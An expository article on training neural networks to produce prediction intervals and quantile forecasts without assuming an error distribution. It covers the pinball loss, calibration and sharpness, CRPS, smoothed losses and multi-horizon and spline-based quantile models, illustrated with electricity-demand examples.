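# Training neural networks to give calibrated prediction intervals without assuming an error distribution

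## Intervals, quantiles and calibration

A probabilistic forecast gives a range or distribution of possible outcomes, while an ordinary forecast gives a single value. A neural network (a function with many weights that a computer adjusts to fit past examples) can produce either kind. What it learns to output depends on its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Squared error, the usual choice, trains the network to estimate the average outcome. Other loss functions train it to estimate the two ends of an interval or a set of quantiles, and several of these do not assume that errors follow the normal distribution or any other named family.

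Electricity demand is a typical use. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey of the field, count power-system operators among the people for whom one number is too little, because they have to balance supply against a demand they cannot know exactly. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator wants tomorrow's peak. A point forecast is 31.0 gigawatts (GW). A 90% prediction interval is 29.4 to 34.2 GW, a lower and an upper bound that should contain the outcome with probability 0.9. A forecast of nine quantiles looks like this:

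| Level τ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand (GW) | 29.7 | 30.1 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 33.3 |

The quantile at level τ is the value that the outcome falls below with probability τ. This forecast gives a 10% chance of a peak under 29.7 GW and a 10% chance of one over 33.3 GW, so those two values bound an 80% interval. An interval with nominal coverage 1 − α and equal probability in each tail runs from the quantile at level α/2 to the quantile at level 1 − α/2. The 90% interval above therefore needs levels 0.05 and 0.95. The top two quantiles in the table are 0.9 GW apart and the bottom two only 0.4 GW, so the forecast is skewed, and demand can exceed the median by more than it can fall below it.

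Let F(y | x) be the probability that the outcome is at most y when the inputs (weather, weekday, recent load) are x. The conditional quantile is the inverse of that function, Q_τ(x) = F⁻¹(τ | x). Quantiles on a dense enough grid of levels estimate the whole predictive distribution (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024, *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*).

### The route through a mean and a variance

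The standard alternative assumes a shape for the errors and has the network fill in the parameters. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trace the usual recipe to a 1994 paper by Nix and Weigend. A mean-variance network outputs two numbers for each input, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and treats the outcome as a draw from the normal distribution with those parameters. As *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) describes the set-up, both numbers can come from one final layer or from two separate networks, and an activation function keeps the variance positive. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the data, which up to a constant is

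L = ½ Σ [ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / σ²(x) ].

The second term is large when the network predicts a small variance but its predicted mean is far from the observed value. The first term penalizes large variances, so the network can't minimize the loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. For any given input, the expected loss is smallest when μ(x) is the true mean and σ²(x) is the true variance, whatever the error distribution. The normal assumption causes problems later, when the forecaster turns the mean and variance into an interval, because the 90% interval μ ± 1.645σ takes its factor of 1.645 from the normal distribution.

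Let the error follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which also has variance 1. It is never negative, it is usually small and it is occasionally large. A network that has learned the mean and the variance perfectly then gives these intervals:

| Nominal coverage | Normal interval | Correct central interval | Outcomes inside the normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.65 to 2.65 | 0.05 to 3.00 | 92.9% |
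| 95% | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.03 to 3.69 | 94.8% |
| 99% | −1.58 to 3.58 | 0.01 to 5.30 | 97.2% |

All three lower bounds are below any possible outcome, so every miss is on the high side. The 99% interval misses nearly three times as often as it should. The 95% interval would pass a check of coverage alone, even though all its misses are on one side.

Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018) ran a test of this kind on artificial data in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*. They drew 200 training points with exponential noise and trained two networks to give 95% intervals. One was a mean-variance network, and the other used a cost function that acts on the two bounds directly. Over ten repetitions, the mean-variance intervals had an average width of 1.07 and contained 93% of new outcomes, while the directly trained intervals had an average width of 0.84 and contained 91%. Some of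 the difference in width comes from the difference in coverage. With normal noise, both networks covered 91%, but the mean-variance intervals were still somewhat wider (1.11 against 0.97), so the skew of the exponential noise probably explains only part of the gap.

The normal assumption can be fairly harmless on real data. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) compared six methods on eight standard regression datasets. Only the paper's own quantile network and a network with normal outputs came close to 95% coverage on all eight. But the comparison scored coverage and width, and a misplaced interval can do well on coverage, as the exponential example shows.

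### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

Methods that avoid the normal assumption often carry the label "distribution-free", and the label has two meanings. Pearce and colleagues apply it to a cost function that assumes no family of error distributions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, apply it to a guarantee, namely that

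P(the new outcome falls inside its interval) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution of the data,

with the probability taken over the training data and the new case together. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that set the width of an interval from a model's errors on held-out data, gives this guarantee if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that it holds even when the underlying model fits extremely badly. The user then pays in width, and the interval may be infinite.

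A loss function alone delivers only the first of these properties. Training reduces the loss on the training examples, but without further assumptions it does not limit how often new outcomes fall outside the intervals. The directly trained network of Pearce and colleagues, for example, assumed no error family and aimed for 95% coverage but achieved 91%. Besher and colleagues list "coverage guarantee" and "parametric assumptions" in separate columns when they compare methods. Neither conformal methods nor ensembles that get their spread by randomising the model make parametric assumptions, but only conformal methods guarantee coverage.

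### Coverage, width and the levels of calibration

Without a guarantee, a forecaster has to check intervals on data that the network has not seen. For n test cases with outcomes yᵢ and bounds Lᵢ and Uᵢ, the two basic measurements are

empirical coverage = (number of cases with Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ) / n

mean width = (1/n) Σ (Uᵢ − Lᵢ).

Many papers call the empirical coverage of prediction intervals PICP (prediction interval coverage probability) and their average width MPIW (mean prediction interval width). Calibration is assessed by comparing empirical coverage with the nominal coverage, 1 − α.

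Calibration extends the same comparison to quantiles. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) describes several forms of calibration in order of strength. The weakest, average calibration, requires that, for every τ, a fraction τ of outcomes across all forecasts fall below the predicted τ-quantile. Even this is stricter than requiring correct coverage. In the exponential example, the 95% interval contains almost exactly the right share of outcomes, but none fall below its lower bound, where 2.5% should.

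Group calibration requires the same property within each chosen subset, such as weekdays, weekends and heatwaves. Adversarial group calibration requires it within every subset of inputs that has non-zero probability. Individual calibration, also called conditional calibration, requires it at every input x, so the predicted quantile must equal the true one and F(Q̂_τ(x) | x) = τ, where Q̂ is the network's estimate.

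Barber and colleagues show that prediction intervals can have the right coverage overall but fail for a whole subgroup. For example, a doctor might give each patient a 95% interval for the fall in blood pressure that a drug will cause. If patients under 25 make up no more than 5% of the clinic, the intervals can be wrong for all of them and still be right for 95% of patients overall, because coverage among older patients can be higher than 95%. Overall coverage is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a young patient's interval is.

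There are two obstacles to requiring conditional calibration. First, nobody can check it directly, because a dataset rarely contains the same input twice, let alone often enough to count how many outcomes fell below a bound. Chung and colleagues note that individual calibration is typically unverifiable from finite data without assumptions. The second obstacle is a theorem due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, which Barber and colleagues restate for coverage. If a method guarantees coverage 1 − α at almost every input for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. This is because the data can never rule out an abrupt change in behaviour exactly at that input.

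Barber and colleagues consider a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use intervals with 99.5% average coverage, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of it. Their main result is that no method that meets the guarantee can have essentially shorter expected length than this crude one. A method can still come close to conditional calibration on distributions that change smoothly with the inputs, and its calibration can be checked on groups chosen in advance.

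### Sharpness subject to calibration

A forecast can also be perfectly calibrated on average and still be useless. The electricity operator could take the daily peaks of the past ten years, cut off the lowest and highest 5%, and issue the remaining range as the interval for every future day. If demand patterns stay stable, the interval will contain the peak on nine days in ten. But it is the same for a January cold spell and a mild Sunday in May, so it doesn't help the operator decide how many power stations to start tomorrow.

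*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) compares two forecasters in a simulation. At each of 10,000 time steps, the simulation drew a state μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster saw μ and gave the correct distribution. The other, the "climatological" forecaster, ignored μ and always gave the long-run distribution of the outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Their 90% intervals had almost the same coverage, 90.0% and 90.7%, but the first forecaster's intervals were 3.29 wide and the second's were 4.65 wide.

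The second forecaster goes wrong by giving the same interval, −2.33 to 2.33, whatever the state. This interval contains 98% of outcomes when the state is 0 and 63% when the state is 2.

The two forecasters differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated their forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Sharpness is usually measured by interval width. Gneiting and colleagues proposed that probabilistic forecasting should aim to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, so a narrow interval is an advantage only if the forecast is calibrated. Much of the later work on neural networks starts from this principle.

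The principle needs a demanding notion of calibration, though, because judging forecasters by average coverage and mean width can favour the wrong one. The following figures illustrate a construction by Gneiting and colleagues that shows this. Suppose that normal errors have a standard deviation of 1 on hard days and 0.4 on easy days, with equally many of each. The correct 90% intervals have widths 3.29 and 1.32, which average 2.30. A forecaster who instead issues widths of 2.97 and 1.49 covers 86.3% of outcomes on hard days and 93.7% on easy days. Overall coverage is still 90%, but the average width falls to 2.23 because the intervals are too narrow on hard days. This is a reason to prefer a proper scoring rule, a single score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the truth. The pinball loss, an absolute error with different weights for predictions that are too low and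 too high, is such a score for one quantile.

### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the model

So far the true distribution has been the only source of uncertainty. A trained network adds another, since it had a limited number of examples and might have come out differently with others. Pearce and colleagues write the outcome as y = f(x) + ε, a systematic part plus noise, and, treating the two sources as independent, split the variance of an outcome around its forecast accordingly:

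σ²_total = σ²_model + σ²_noise.

Data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from chance and from influences that the inputs leave out. Collecting more data with the same inputs will not reduce it, but adding an input might. For example, a demand model without temperature has more noise than one with it. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about the fitted function. It is large where training examples are sparse and shrinks as more are added. A prediction interval for y has to reflect both kinds of uncertainty, while a confidence interval for f(x) has to reflect only model uncertainty.

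Most of the loss functions that train intervals or quantiles capture only the noise in the data. Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one adjustable weight and ten training points, all at x = 1. Training finds the correct upper bound there, 0.9. At x = 2 the network returns 1.8 because its output is proportional to its input, but none of the training points indicate whether that bound is correct. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz likewise treat quantiles trained with the pinball loss as estimates of data noise alone, and build a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

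Mean-variance networks share this limitation, and overfitting can make their variance output useless. For a single training example with error r, the loss ½(log σ² + r²/σ²) is lowest at σ² = r². A large network can fit its training points almost exactly, including their noise, and as r approaches zero, so does the predicted variance. Jordahn and colleagues found that without held-out data to recalibrate these networks, their predicted variances shrink to nearly zero, which makes their uncertainty estimates on new data extremely poor.

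The common remedy for the missing part is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights and use their disagreement at a given input to estimate model uncertainty. The weight of that disagreement relative to the noise has to be determined empirically. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) chose the ratio on validation data for each of 17 regression datasets. At the nominal coverage, its combined intervals were on average 28.3% narrower than calibrated intervals built from one of the two components alone, and 17.5% narrower than those built from the other.

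## How the pinball loss makes a network learn a quantile

The pinball loss compares an outcome y with a network's output q at a chosen level τ:

ρ_τ(y, q) = τ (y − q) if y ≥ q,

ρ_τ(y, q) = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

Many papers call the pinball loss the quantile loss or the check loss. In the electricity example, the upper bound of 34.2 GW is a forecast of the quantile at level 0.95. The loss is 0.95 if the peak turns out to be 35.2 GW, which is 1 GW above the forecast, but only 0.05 if the peak is 33.2 GW, which is 1 GW below it. Because the loss is 19 times as large when the forecast is too low, training raises the output until outcomes above it are rare. At τ = 0.5, errors of the same size in either direction give the same loss, and the best output is the median.

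### Why the best output is the quantile

Fix one input x and let F be the distribution of the outcome there. The expected loss of an output q is

E(q) = τ ∫_q^∞ (y − q) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫_{−∞}^q (q − y) dF(y).

Now raise q slightly. Outcomes above q, which have probability 1 − F(q), come closer, and each saves τ per unit. Outcomes below q, which have probability F(q), get further away, and each costs 1 − τ per unit. The derivative is therefore

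E′(q) = −τ (1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ) F(q) = F(q) − τ.

The derivative of the expected pinball loss with respect to the prediction q is zero where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the quantile at level τ. Since F never decreases, the derivative is negative below that quantile and positive above it, so the quantile minimizes the expected loss.

The derivation used no formula for F, so the minimiser is a τ-quantile whether the errors are normal, skewed or two-peaked. The result also holds without a density. *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (Steinwart and Christmann, 2011) proves that the minimisers are exactly the τ-quantiles even if the distribution has gaps or puts positive probability on single values.

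The unequal costs in the pinball loss can represent actual monetary costs. Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, consider someone who must choose a water level to protect against. Each extra centimetre of protection costs c, and each centimetre of water above the protected level does damage l. The choice with the lowest expected cost is the forecast quantile at level 1 − c/l. If a centimetre of flooding does ten times the damage that a centimetre of protection costs, then τ = 0.9. If the cost were quadratic in the error, the best choice would be the forecast mean.

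### Ten outcomes

Suppose the outcomes are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, each occurring once, and τ = 0.9. The total loss for any output is 0.9 times the sum of its distances to the outcomes above it, plus 0.1 times the sum of its distances to the outcomes below it.

| Output q | Distance to outcomes above | Distance to outcomes below | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
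| 8 | 3 | 28 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 36 | 4.5 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 55 | 5.5 |

The mean, 5.5, minimises squared error but gives a high pinball loss. The pinball loss is lowest for any output from 9 to 10. Between those values, nine outcomes lie below the output, each with a weight of 0.1, and one lies above it, with a weight of 0.9. The total weights on the two sides are equal, so moving the output within this range doesn't change the loss. The 0.9 quantile is usually defined as the smallest of these values, 9.

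Sorting the ten numbers would have given the same answer without a loss function, but it stops working once there are inputs, because too few outcomes share the same x. Minimising a loss still works if we replace q with a function of x and add up the losses over the data. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) traces the loss with two slopes back at least to Edgeworth in 1888. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended it from single samples to linear models, with the sum of absolute residuals as a special case. *A Quantile Regression Neural Network Approach to Estimating the Conditional Density* (Taylor, 2000) replaced the linear model with a neural network to forecast financial returns over several periods, where risk managers care most about the tails. On daily exchange rates, Taylor found the network a useful alternative to quantiles from GARCH models, which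 forecast the variance from recent price movements.

A fitted linear model comes close to the count in the ten-outcome example. Koenker shows that if the model has p coefficients, including an intercept, and N of its n training outcomes lie strictly below the fitted surface, then N/n ≤ τ ≤ (N + p)/n, barring coincidences in the data. With 1,000 observations, ten coefficients and τ = 0.9, between 890 and 900 outcomes must lie below the surface.

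The argument also applies to a network that adds an adjustable constant to its output. At the best value of that constant, N ≤ τn ≤ N + Z, where Z is the number of training outcomes that the output matches exactly. A large network can match many of them, and then the inequality hardly restricts N.

### What one training example does

Gradient descent trains a network by changing its weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Each step depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which for the pinball loss takes only two values:

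−τ if y > q, and 1 − τ if y < q.

If a model is a single adjustable number q, trained on the pinball loss with τ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each outcome y above q raises it by 0.09 and each outcome below lowers it by 0.01, however far away the outcome is. The output settles where these steps cancel, with nine outcomes below it for each one above. Under squared error, the derivative is 2(q − y), so an outcome 100 units away moves q 100 times as far as an outcome one unit away.

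This makes the fitted quantile resistant to extreme outcomes. If the 10 in the example becomes 1,000, the mean rises from 5.5 to 104.5, but the quantile at level 0.85 stays at 9. Koenker describes the general property that probability can move around on either side of a quantile without changing it, as long as none crosses it. At τ = 0.9, however, the same change widens the range of equally good outputs from 9–10 to 9–1,000, because the only outcome above 9 sets the upper end of the range.

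The bound applies only to the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. The derivative with respect to a weight is that value multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the weight, which can be very large when the inputs are unusual. An error in an input, such as a mistyped temperature, can therefore do more harm than an error in the target, such as a mistyped demand figure.

When a network predicts several quantile levels, one outcome can move two outputs towards each other. If the outcome falls between the outputs for levels 0.85 and 0.95, the derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs are −0.85 and 0.05, so the lower output moves up much more than the higher one moves down. Sluijterman, Kreuwel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss* that one such update can make the two outputs cross.

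### Extreme levels learn slowly

Averaged over outcomes, the derivative is F(q) − τ. For standard normal outcomes, its size when the output is one standard deviation away from the correct quantile is as follows:

| Level τ | Density at the quantile | Output one unit too low | Output one unit too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.289 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 0.027 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

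At level 0.99, an output that starts too high comes down very slowly, because the average derivative can never exceed 1 − τ = 0.01. The steps are also erratic. Even when the output equals the true 0.99-quantile, a random batch of 32 training examples has a 0.99³², or 72%, chance of containing no outcome above it. Those batches push the output down, and the rest push it up by more.

Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, can offset part of the slowness, but they can't make up for the scarcity of data in the tail. For large samples, the standard error of a sample quantile is approximately √(τ(1 − τ)/n) divided by the density at the quantile. With 1,000 normally distributed outcomes, this is 0.04 standard deviations for the median and 0.12 for the 0.99-quantile. A network has to estimate the quantile for every input, and most inputs have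 far fewer than 1,000 relevant examples.

### How close a nearly minimal loss brings the output

Training never reaches the exact minimum, so it matters how far from the quantile an output can be when its expected loss is only slightly too high. Integrating the derivative gives the excess loss of an output that lies t above the true quantile Q:

E(Q + t) − E(Q) = ∫₀ᵗ [F(Q + s) − τ] ds ≈ ½ f(Q) t²,

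where f is the density, and the approximation holds for small t. Steinwart and Christmann derive a version of this formula that also allows for single values with positive probability. With standard normal outcomes, an output 0.1 too high adds 0.0020 to the expected loss at the median and only 0.00012 at level 0.99. In a loss that sums many levels with equal weight, errors in the tails therefore count for little.

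Steinwart and Christmann turn the formula into a bound that covers all inputs at once. In its simplest case, all outcomes lie between −1 and 1. At every input, the stretch of length s on either side of the quantile has probability at least b·s, for every s up to some distance a. Then any function with values in the same range satisfies

root-mean-square distance to the true quantile ≤ 2 √(excess expected loss / (a b)).

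To cut the guaranteed distance by a factor of ten, training has to cut the excess loss by a factor of 100.

The bound needs the condition on probability near the quantile. In the ten-outcome example with τ = 0.89, the only correct answer is 9, but an output of 10 raises the average loss by just 0.01 because no outcome lies between 9 and 10. When the density falls linearly to zero at the quantile, the square root in the bound becomes a cube root, which is weaker. When a single value has positive probability and τ falls strictly inside the jump in F, as with rainfall on mostly dry days, the distance from the output to the quantile shrinks in proportion to the excess loss, which is better than the square root.

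Steinwart and Christmann call the other condition, bounded outcomes, crucial. Rescaling extends the result to any finite range, but normally distributed errors are unbounded, so the result doesn't formally cover them. Electricity demand meets the condition because it has a physical ceiling.

The inequality applies to any function, including a neural network, but it cannot be used to predict how small a network's excess loss will be. The learning rates that Steinwart and Christmann prove are for support vector machines, an older method that uses kernel functions. A forecaster also cannot compute the bound from data alone, because the excess is measured from the lowest achievable loss, which is unknown, and the constants a and b depend on the unknown distribution.

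### The kink and its smoothed versions

The loss has a corner at y = q, so it has no derivative there. Any value from −τ to 1 − τ can be used in its place. Yao and Franklin (2026) report in *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* that XGBoost, a library for boosted decision trees, uses 1 − τ.

Researchers disagree about whether the corner is a problem for networks. *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation* (2019) smooths the loss before training because of the corner. *A Review on Quantile Regression for Stochastic Computer Experiments* (2019) notes that methods using only first derivatives don't need those derivatives to be continuous. The review seems right for ordinary training, since an output almost never equals a continuous outcome exactly. Some researchers smooth the loss anyway. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using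 machine learning* (2026) uses a smoothing constant of 10⁻⁵, which leaves the loss practically unchanged, to train a one-layer network on 429,210 examples with Adam.

The second derivative is a more serious obstacle. It is zero everywhere except at the corner, so optimisers that use curvature to choose their steps have nothing to work with. XGBoost is one such method and L-BFGS, which some people use for small networks, is another. Three smoothed versions, written with u = y − q, are:

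- **Huber.** Replace the distance |u| with u²/(2δ) when |u| ≤ δ and with |u| − δ/2 otherwise, and keep the weights τ and 1 − τ. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) uses this form with δ = 0.05 so that L-BFGS can train the model.
- **Logistic.** Use τu + s log(1 + e^(−u/s)), which approaches the pinball loss as s shrinks.
- **Gaussian convolution.** Average the pinball loss over normal noise with standard deviation h added to u. The derivative with respect to the output becomes Φ((q − y)/h) − τ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so it rises gradually from −τ to 1 − τ.

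Smoothing the pinball loss changes which quantile the network learns. Setting the average derivative of the Gaussian version to zero shows that its minimiser is the τ-quantile of the outcome plus the added noise. The logistic version works the same way with logistic noise. If the outcomes are normal with standard deviation 1, Gaussian smoothing with h = 0.1 moves every quantile 0.5% further from the mean, and h = 0.5 moves it 12% further. Sluijterman and colleagues observed this outward bias for the logistic version and for their own arctangent version, and found that it makes intervals slightly too wide.

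The Huber version can err in the opposite direction, shifting the estimate inward, towards the median. With a very large δ, it becomes a squared error with unequal weights, and for standard normal outcomes at τ = 0.9 its minimiser is 0.86 instead of the true quantile, 1.28. With a small δ, the inward shift is about (τ − ½)δ, which is 0.02 for δ = 0.05 at the same τ.

All these constants are in the units of the outcome, so Sluijterman and colleagues advise standardising the outcomes first. They found that values of s between 0.05 and 0.1 then worked well with boosted trees. The 2019 review describes how to remove most of the bias by training repeatedly with a smaller smoothing constant each time.

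### Two outputs make an interval

To get a prediction interval, give the network two outputs, L(x) at level α/2 and U(x) at level 1 − α/2, and minimise the sum of their pinball losses. Each term contains only one of the outputs, so the expected sum is lowest when both equal their own quantiles. For a continuous outcome,

P(L ≤ y ≤ U) = (1 − α/2) − α/2 = 1 − α.

The pinball losses for the endpoints L and U sum to (α/2)(U − L) when the outcome falls anywhere inside the interval. When it falls outside, the sum also includes the distance from the outcome to the nearer endpoint. Multiplying this sum by 2/α gives the interval score.

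This central interval is not always the shortest. For the exponential errors with mean 1 discussed earlier, the central 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00. The range from 0 to 2.30 also contains 90% of outcomes and is 0.64 narrower. Pinball training can target any two quantile levels 0.9 apart, but the user has to choose them before training.

The coverage calculation holds for the true quantiles, but Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2025) stress in *Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction* that an interval between two fitted quantiles has no finite-sample coverage guarantee. Chung and colleagues also prove that a lower pinball loss on a finite dataset can come with worse average calibration.

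### From single levels to the whole distribution

A forecast that is best at one level may be worse at another. Laio and Tamea draw the practical consequence: people with different ratios of protection cost to damage can rank the same forecasters differently. One way to get a single number is to average over all levels. Twice the pinball loss, integrated over τ from 0 to 1, is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard score for a whole predictive distribution. Its usual definition looks quite different:

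CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where F is now the forecast distribution and 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For a single-valued forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error.

The proof that the two agree begins by splitting the integral over levels at F(y), the level at which the outcome itself falls. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a pretrained model for tables of data, writes the score this way, with Q_τ for the forecast quantile:

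2 ∫₀¹ ρ_τ(y, Q_τ) dτ = ∫₀^{F(y)} 2τ (y − Q_τ) dτ + ∫_{F(y)}^1 2(1 − τ)(Q_τ − y) dτ.

We can write y − Q_τ in the first term as the integral of 1 over all z between Q_τ and y, then swap the order of integration. Each z below y contributes at exactly the levels τ where Q_τ ≤ z, which means τ ≤ F(z). The inner integral of 2τ from 0 to F(z) is F(z)², so the first term equals ∫_{−∞}^y F(z)² dz. The same steps turn the second term into ∫_y^∞ (1 − F(z))² dz, and the sum of the two terms is the CRPS.

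A network that outputs a grid of quantiles and is trained on the sum of their pinball losses therefore minimises an approximation to the CRPS. Suppose the peak is 32.0 GW on the day of the nine-quantile electricity forecast. The nine pinball losses add up to 2.82 GW, and twice their average, the approximate CRPS, is 0.63 GW. Forecasting only the median, 31.0 GW, would have scored 1.0 GW.

The approximation depends on the grid. Yao and Franklin use the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring levels with straight lines, on ten levels from 0.05 to 0.95. Applied to the nine electricity quantiles, the rule gives 0.53 GW instead of 0.63 because it leaves out everything below level 0.1 and above level 0.9. CRPS figures computed on different grids are therefore not directly comparable, and a grid that stops at 0.9 does not measure the quality of the tail above that level.

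## Predicting many quantiles or the whole distribution

The simplest network for learning several quantiles at once has K linear outputs after its last hidden layer, one for each level τ₁ < … < τ_K. The loss for one example is the sum of the pinball losses at these levels, Σ_k ρ_{τ_k}(y, q_k(x)). The outputs share all the hidden layers, so if the last one has 100 units, each extra level adds only 101 parameters (100 weights and a bias).

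*Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) describes two disadvantages of predicting a grid of quantiles. Forecasting a level outside the grid generally requires retraining, and the predicted value for a higher quantile can fall below that for a lower one.

### Many future steps at once

A grid operator usually wants a forecast for each of the next 24 hours. Recursive forecasting trains a network to predict one step ahead and feeds each prediction back in as if it were an observation. Errors accumulate, and the procedure gives wrong quantiles even if the network predicts each one-step quantile perfectly. For a random walk starting at 0 with standard normal steps, feeding the 0.9-quantile back in gives 30.8 after 24 steps, while the true 0.9-quantile is 6.3, because 24 such large steps in a row are far rarer than one in ten.

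*A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, 2017) predicts all the future steps directly. The network outputs a matrix with one row per step and one column per quantile level, so 24 hourly steps and nine levels give 216 numbers. The loss is the sum of the 216 pinball losses, weighted if some hours or levels matter more.

A recurrent network reads the past of the series step by step and keeps a running summary. A second network combines that summary with known information about the future, such as holidays and planned promotions, to produce one vector for each future step and one that all steps share. A third network, with the same weights for every step, predicts each step's quantiles from that step's vector, the shared vector and the step's known inputs.

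Wen and colleagues trained their model with a scheme they call forking sequences, which attaches a copy of the output networks to every time step of the recurrent network. One pass through a series then trains the model on every date at which it could have made a forecast, whereas the usual method cuts each series at many random dates and treats each piece as a separate example. Near the end of the data, where some outcomes are still missing, the loss leaves out the terms for those outcomes. They found that forking sequences made training much more stable and improved the forecasts.

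*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) keeps the direct multi-step design but changes the network that produces the forecasts. The model takes three kinds of input: fixed facts about a series, inputs whose future values are known, and other series observed only in the past. Recurrent layers handle short-range patterns, and self-attention layers, which let each time step draw on any earlier one, handle long-range patterns. The output is still a set of quantiles for each horizon, and *VAEneu* (2024) classes the model as multi-horizon quantile regression. Neither design explicitly keeps the quantiles in order.

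### The level as an extra input

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz removed the grid by making τ an input. Their network computes f(x, τ), a single number, and training draws a fresh τ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each example in each batch. The expected loss is the pinball loss averaged over all levels, which is half the CRPS. After training, the network can predict any quantile. Each level needs its own forward pass, but many can run in parallel.

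Uniform sampling has a weakness in the tails: only one draw in a hundred is above 0.99, and the gradients there are small anyway.

On five of the eight datasets in the earlier comparison, the quantile network gave narrower intervals than the network with normal outputs. Its intervals were equally wide on one dataset and wider on two. On three of the five where they were narrower, its coverage was also one or two percentage points lower, so the advantage in width is smaller than it looks.

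The same idea appeared in reinforcement learning, where the quantity to forecast is the total reward an agent will collect. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the network as a function that turns uniform random numbers into draws from the target distribution. F⁻¹(τ) has distribution F when τ is uniform, so a network trained this way can also generate samples. *DFAC Framework* (2021) describes how the network processes τ as an input. The network computes cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63, and one further layer turns these 64 numbers into a vector as long as the feature vector from the other inputs, so that the two can be combined. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) applied the design to forecasting.

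Most of the cosine terms rise and fall several times as τ goes from 0 to 1, and the output is not constrained to increase with τ. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz found that learning all levels jointly greatly reduced crossing in a simulated example, but the method does not guarantee that crossing won't occur.

### A curve for the whole quantile function

A network can also output the parameters of a curve that is increasing by construction. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs* (2019) represents the quantile function as a spline, a curve made by joining simple pieces. A recurrent network outputs the spline's parameters and is trained to minimise the CRPS. The spline is a function of τ, so a single pass gives the quantile at every level.

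That design lets the network choose the knots, the points where the pieces meet. Park, Maddix and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing for Distribution-free Time Series Forecasting*, argue that this freedom makes training harder and hurts accuracy, especially in the tails. Their simpler version fixes the knots at chosen quantile levels. The network outputs the lowest quantile and the non-negative step from each quantile to the next. Straight lines connect the knots, and exponential curves extend the function beyond the outermost ones. A second version adds adjustable pieces between the knots and a choice of tail curves.

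Exponential tails can extend the nine-quantile electricity forecast beyond its lowest and highest levels, 0.1 and 0.9. The 0.8-quantile was 32.4 GW and the 0.9-quantile was 33.3 GW, so halving the probability of a higher peak added 0.9 GW. An exponential tail adds the same amount for each further halving, which puts the 0.95-quantile at 34.2 GW and the 0.975-quantile at 35.1 GW. In the lower tail, each halving subtracts 0.4 GW, which puts the 0.05-quantile at 29.3 GW. The operator's 90% interval is therefore 29.3 to 34.2 GW.

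But the method assumes a parametric tail, even though it is called distribution-free. For standard normal outcomes, extending the tail this way from the correct 0.8- and 0.9-quantiles gives a 0.99-quantile of 2.74 instead of 2.33. Adding knots further out reduces this error if there are enough data to learn them.

Because the lines between knots are straight, the pinball loss between two knots is a product of two linear functions of τ, and its integral has an exact formula. Park and colleagues also derive one for the tails. Training can therefore use the CRPS itself instead of a sum over a grid. If the peak is 32.0 GW, the completed electricity forecast has a CRPS of 0.57 GW, of which the two tails contribute 0.05 GW.

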